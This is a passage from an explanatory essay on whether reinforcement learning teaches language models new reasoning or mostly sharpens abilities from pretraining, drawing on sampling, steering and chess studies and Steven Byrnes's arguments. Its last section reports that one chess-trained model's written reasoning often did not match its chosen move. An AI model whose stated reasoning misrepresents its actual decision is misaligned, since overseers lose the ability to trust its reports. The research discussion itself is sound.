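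But the reasoning model determined where to intervene, and the researchers had trained the steering vectors to reproduce its next tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can carry out many of the steps once they have been chosen for it. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, 40–50% of the gap on MATH-500 remained. The researchers also acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could partly reflect limits of their method.

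*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a steering vector taken from a base model made a reasoning model backtrack, or abandon an approach. Neither that vector nor one taken from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. The base model had a related internal pattern, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack.

### Sampling whole replies

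Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the base model's weights alone and changed how software chose among its replies. They raised the probability of each complete reply to a power α and rescaled:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With α above 1, replies that were already probable become even more probable. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time. Suppose one reply starts with A and has a probability of 40%, while three others start with B and have 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 69%, since B is the more likely first token. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies makes A the first token 57% of the time (0.16 against 3 × 0.04), because A leads to the most probable reply.

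Software can't list every possible reply, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program rewrites a reply from a random point onward, compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, and tends to keep the more likely one. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and a smaller instruction-tuned model, this nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on a programming test. The program had no answer key, so the base models must already have given sound solutions relatively high probability.

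A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times as fast and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports little or no gain from Karan and Du's method on harder problems. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% both with ordinary sampling and with their method, and 11.1% with greedy decoding. Across those problems and 30 from 2025, their method raised the share of replies without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Like majority voting, the method can't help much when the model's most likely answers are wrong.

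### Twenty steps in a row

Researchers at NVIDIA disputed the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. In *ProRL* (2025), they reported that longer training let models solve problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. They concluded that, with enough training on unfamiliar tasks, reinforcement learning can find solution methods that base models lack.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that such failures show that the model lacks a method. In his example, a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises a base model's accuracy on each step from 10% to 95%. The table shows the resulting chance of solving problems of different lengths, assuming that the steps are independent.

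| Steps in the problem | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 1,000 attempts | After training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Almost certain | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 36% |

On a 20-step problem, training turns near-certain failure into frequent success, even though the base model could already write every step. With the same change on a three-step problem, the base model would catch up after enough attempts, as in one of Yue and colleagues' results. So the length of the problems may explain part of the disagreement about pass@k. A base model can score zero because it lacks a method or because it is too unreliable to finish.

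Byrnes would not call an improvement from 10% to 95% a new solution method. That seems right, but the improvement still lets someone solve the 20-step problem, which the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. To find out whether the method is new, researchers have to check how likely the base model is to take each step, as they can in chess.

### Rare moves in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games. They then gave the models supervised training on traces that listed possible continuations of a game, followed by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution. The models' traces contained only chess moves, with no ordinary language.

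In chess, the researchers could calculate the probability a model gave each legal move. They sampled 128 traces per puzzle before and after reinforcement learning to see how those probabilities changed. On easy puzzles, the training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles.

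They also tested whether reinforcement learning had simply raised the model's earlier probabilities to a power, as Karan and Du's method does. This explanation fit only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a lot between positions. So the training did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences everywhere.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to choose moves it hardly ever chose after supervised training, but not that reinforcement learning invented those moves. A move with a probability of 4% would still turn up at least once in 16 independent attempts about 48% of the time. Among the models whose compute Shen and colleagues varied, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning for all but the smallest, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

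The quality of the earlier imitation also mattered. Models that were better at predicting human games before reinforcement learning performed better after the same amount of it, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A similar pattern appeared for mathematics in a 1-billion-parameter language model.

Reinforcement learning may soon stop helping when pretraining has not prepared a model for the task. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters soon stopped improving when trained on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Training them first on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 made their reasoning more thorough but did not raise the level at which their performance stopped improving. The researchers suspect that the models had learned too little about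 chess from their pretraining text.

### Byrnes's case for imitation

In 2026, Byrnes argued that language models still get most of their capabilities from imitation, though he agreed that reinforcement learning makes a large practical difference.

Byrnes bases part of his argument on how much information each kind of training supplies. When a model writes a 10,000-token solution, a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information about it, while next-token prediction on a text of the same length corrects the model 10,000 times. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

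He also compares how far each stage moves a model towards solving a task. In an example with invented numbers, random output solves the task with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. In bits, the contributions are

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

so imitation accounts for about 97% of the total. But by this measure, learning to write grammatical English would count for far more than learning to do mathematics, because nearly all random output isn't English at all.

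People who commented on the argument made a similar objection. Much of what a model learns from text is facts that don't help it reason, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A general strategy for reasoning might take very little information to specify and still matter much more. Byrnes agreed that counting information is different from measuring capabilities, and changed that section's heading to make this clear.

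Another commenter asked why companies would use 20% or more of their training compute on reinforcement learning if it taught models so little. One answer was that further pretraining has diminishing returns, so reinforcement learning can be worthwhile even if it adds little information. Byrnes replied that reinforcement learning changes the model only slightly, but the change happens to improve what companies care about most. Neither answer shows how much of a model's reasoning came from each stage.

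Byrnes relies partly on results from Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and colleagues, but warns against leaning on them too heavily. The models in these studies were openly available, had at most 32 billion parameters, were well behind the best models of 2026, and had been through much less reinforcement learning than companies now use. One commenter asked whether anyone had given a 2026 frontier base model 1,000 attempts at current programming or competition problems, and nobody in the discussion pointed to such a test.

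The best current models have solved open mathematical problems, which is hard to explain as copying known solutions. Byrnes replies that mathematicians who study these results can generally understand them using existing human concepts. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge within days. AlphaZero gained nearly all its knowledge through reinforcement learning, whereas a language model starts with concepts from human writing.

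### What readable traces indicate

Byrnes's other main evidence is that traces are still mostly readable. Imitating human text produces readable steps, but a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on their wording. If reinforcement learning had completely reshaped a model's reasoning, Byrnes would expect its traces to drift towards something like a string of unrelated words. Current traces can be odd, but they are much closer to ordinary English than to that.

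This is reasonable evidence that the wording of traces comes from imitation, but much weaker evidence about the calculations behind them. One commenter pointed out that experts often reach an idea through hunches they can't put into words, then write it up in ordinary language. A model's internal processing could likewise change a great deal while its written steps stayed readable. Byrnes answered that he was ruling out only a complete transformation, like that of a teenager who becomes a research mathematician and whose later notes would make no sense to her younger self.

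Reasoning may also stay readable because models can already use human language to carry results from one step to the next before reinforcement learning begins. A model could keep doing this even if training greatly improved its choice of steps.

Developers also make traces more readable on purpose, which weakens the inference for released models. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), R1-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning after pretraining, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. This fits Byrnes's expectation that rewards alone make writing less readable. R1's traces are more readable partly because DeepSeek addressed the problem by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training.

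A readable trace may also have little to do with the model's final choice. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to play chess. When supervised training first taught the model to name the best move directly, reinforcement learning produced the strongest player, but its reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. When supervised training used sequences of several moves instead, the model played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves.
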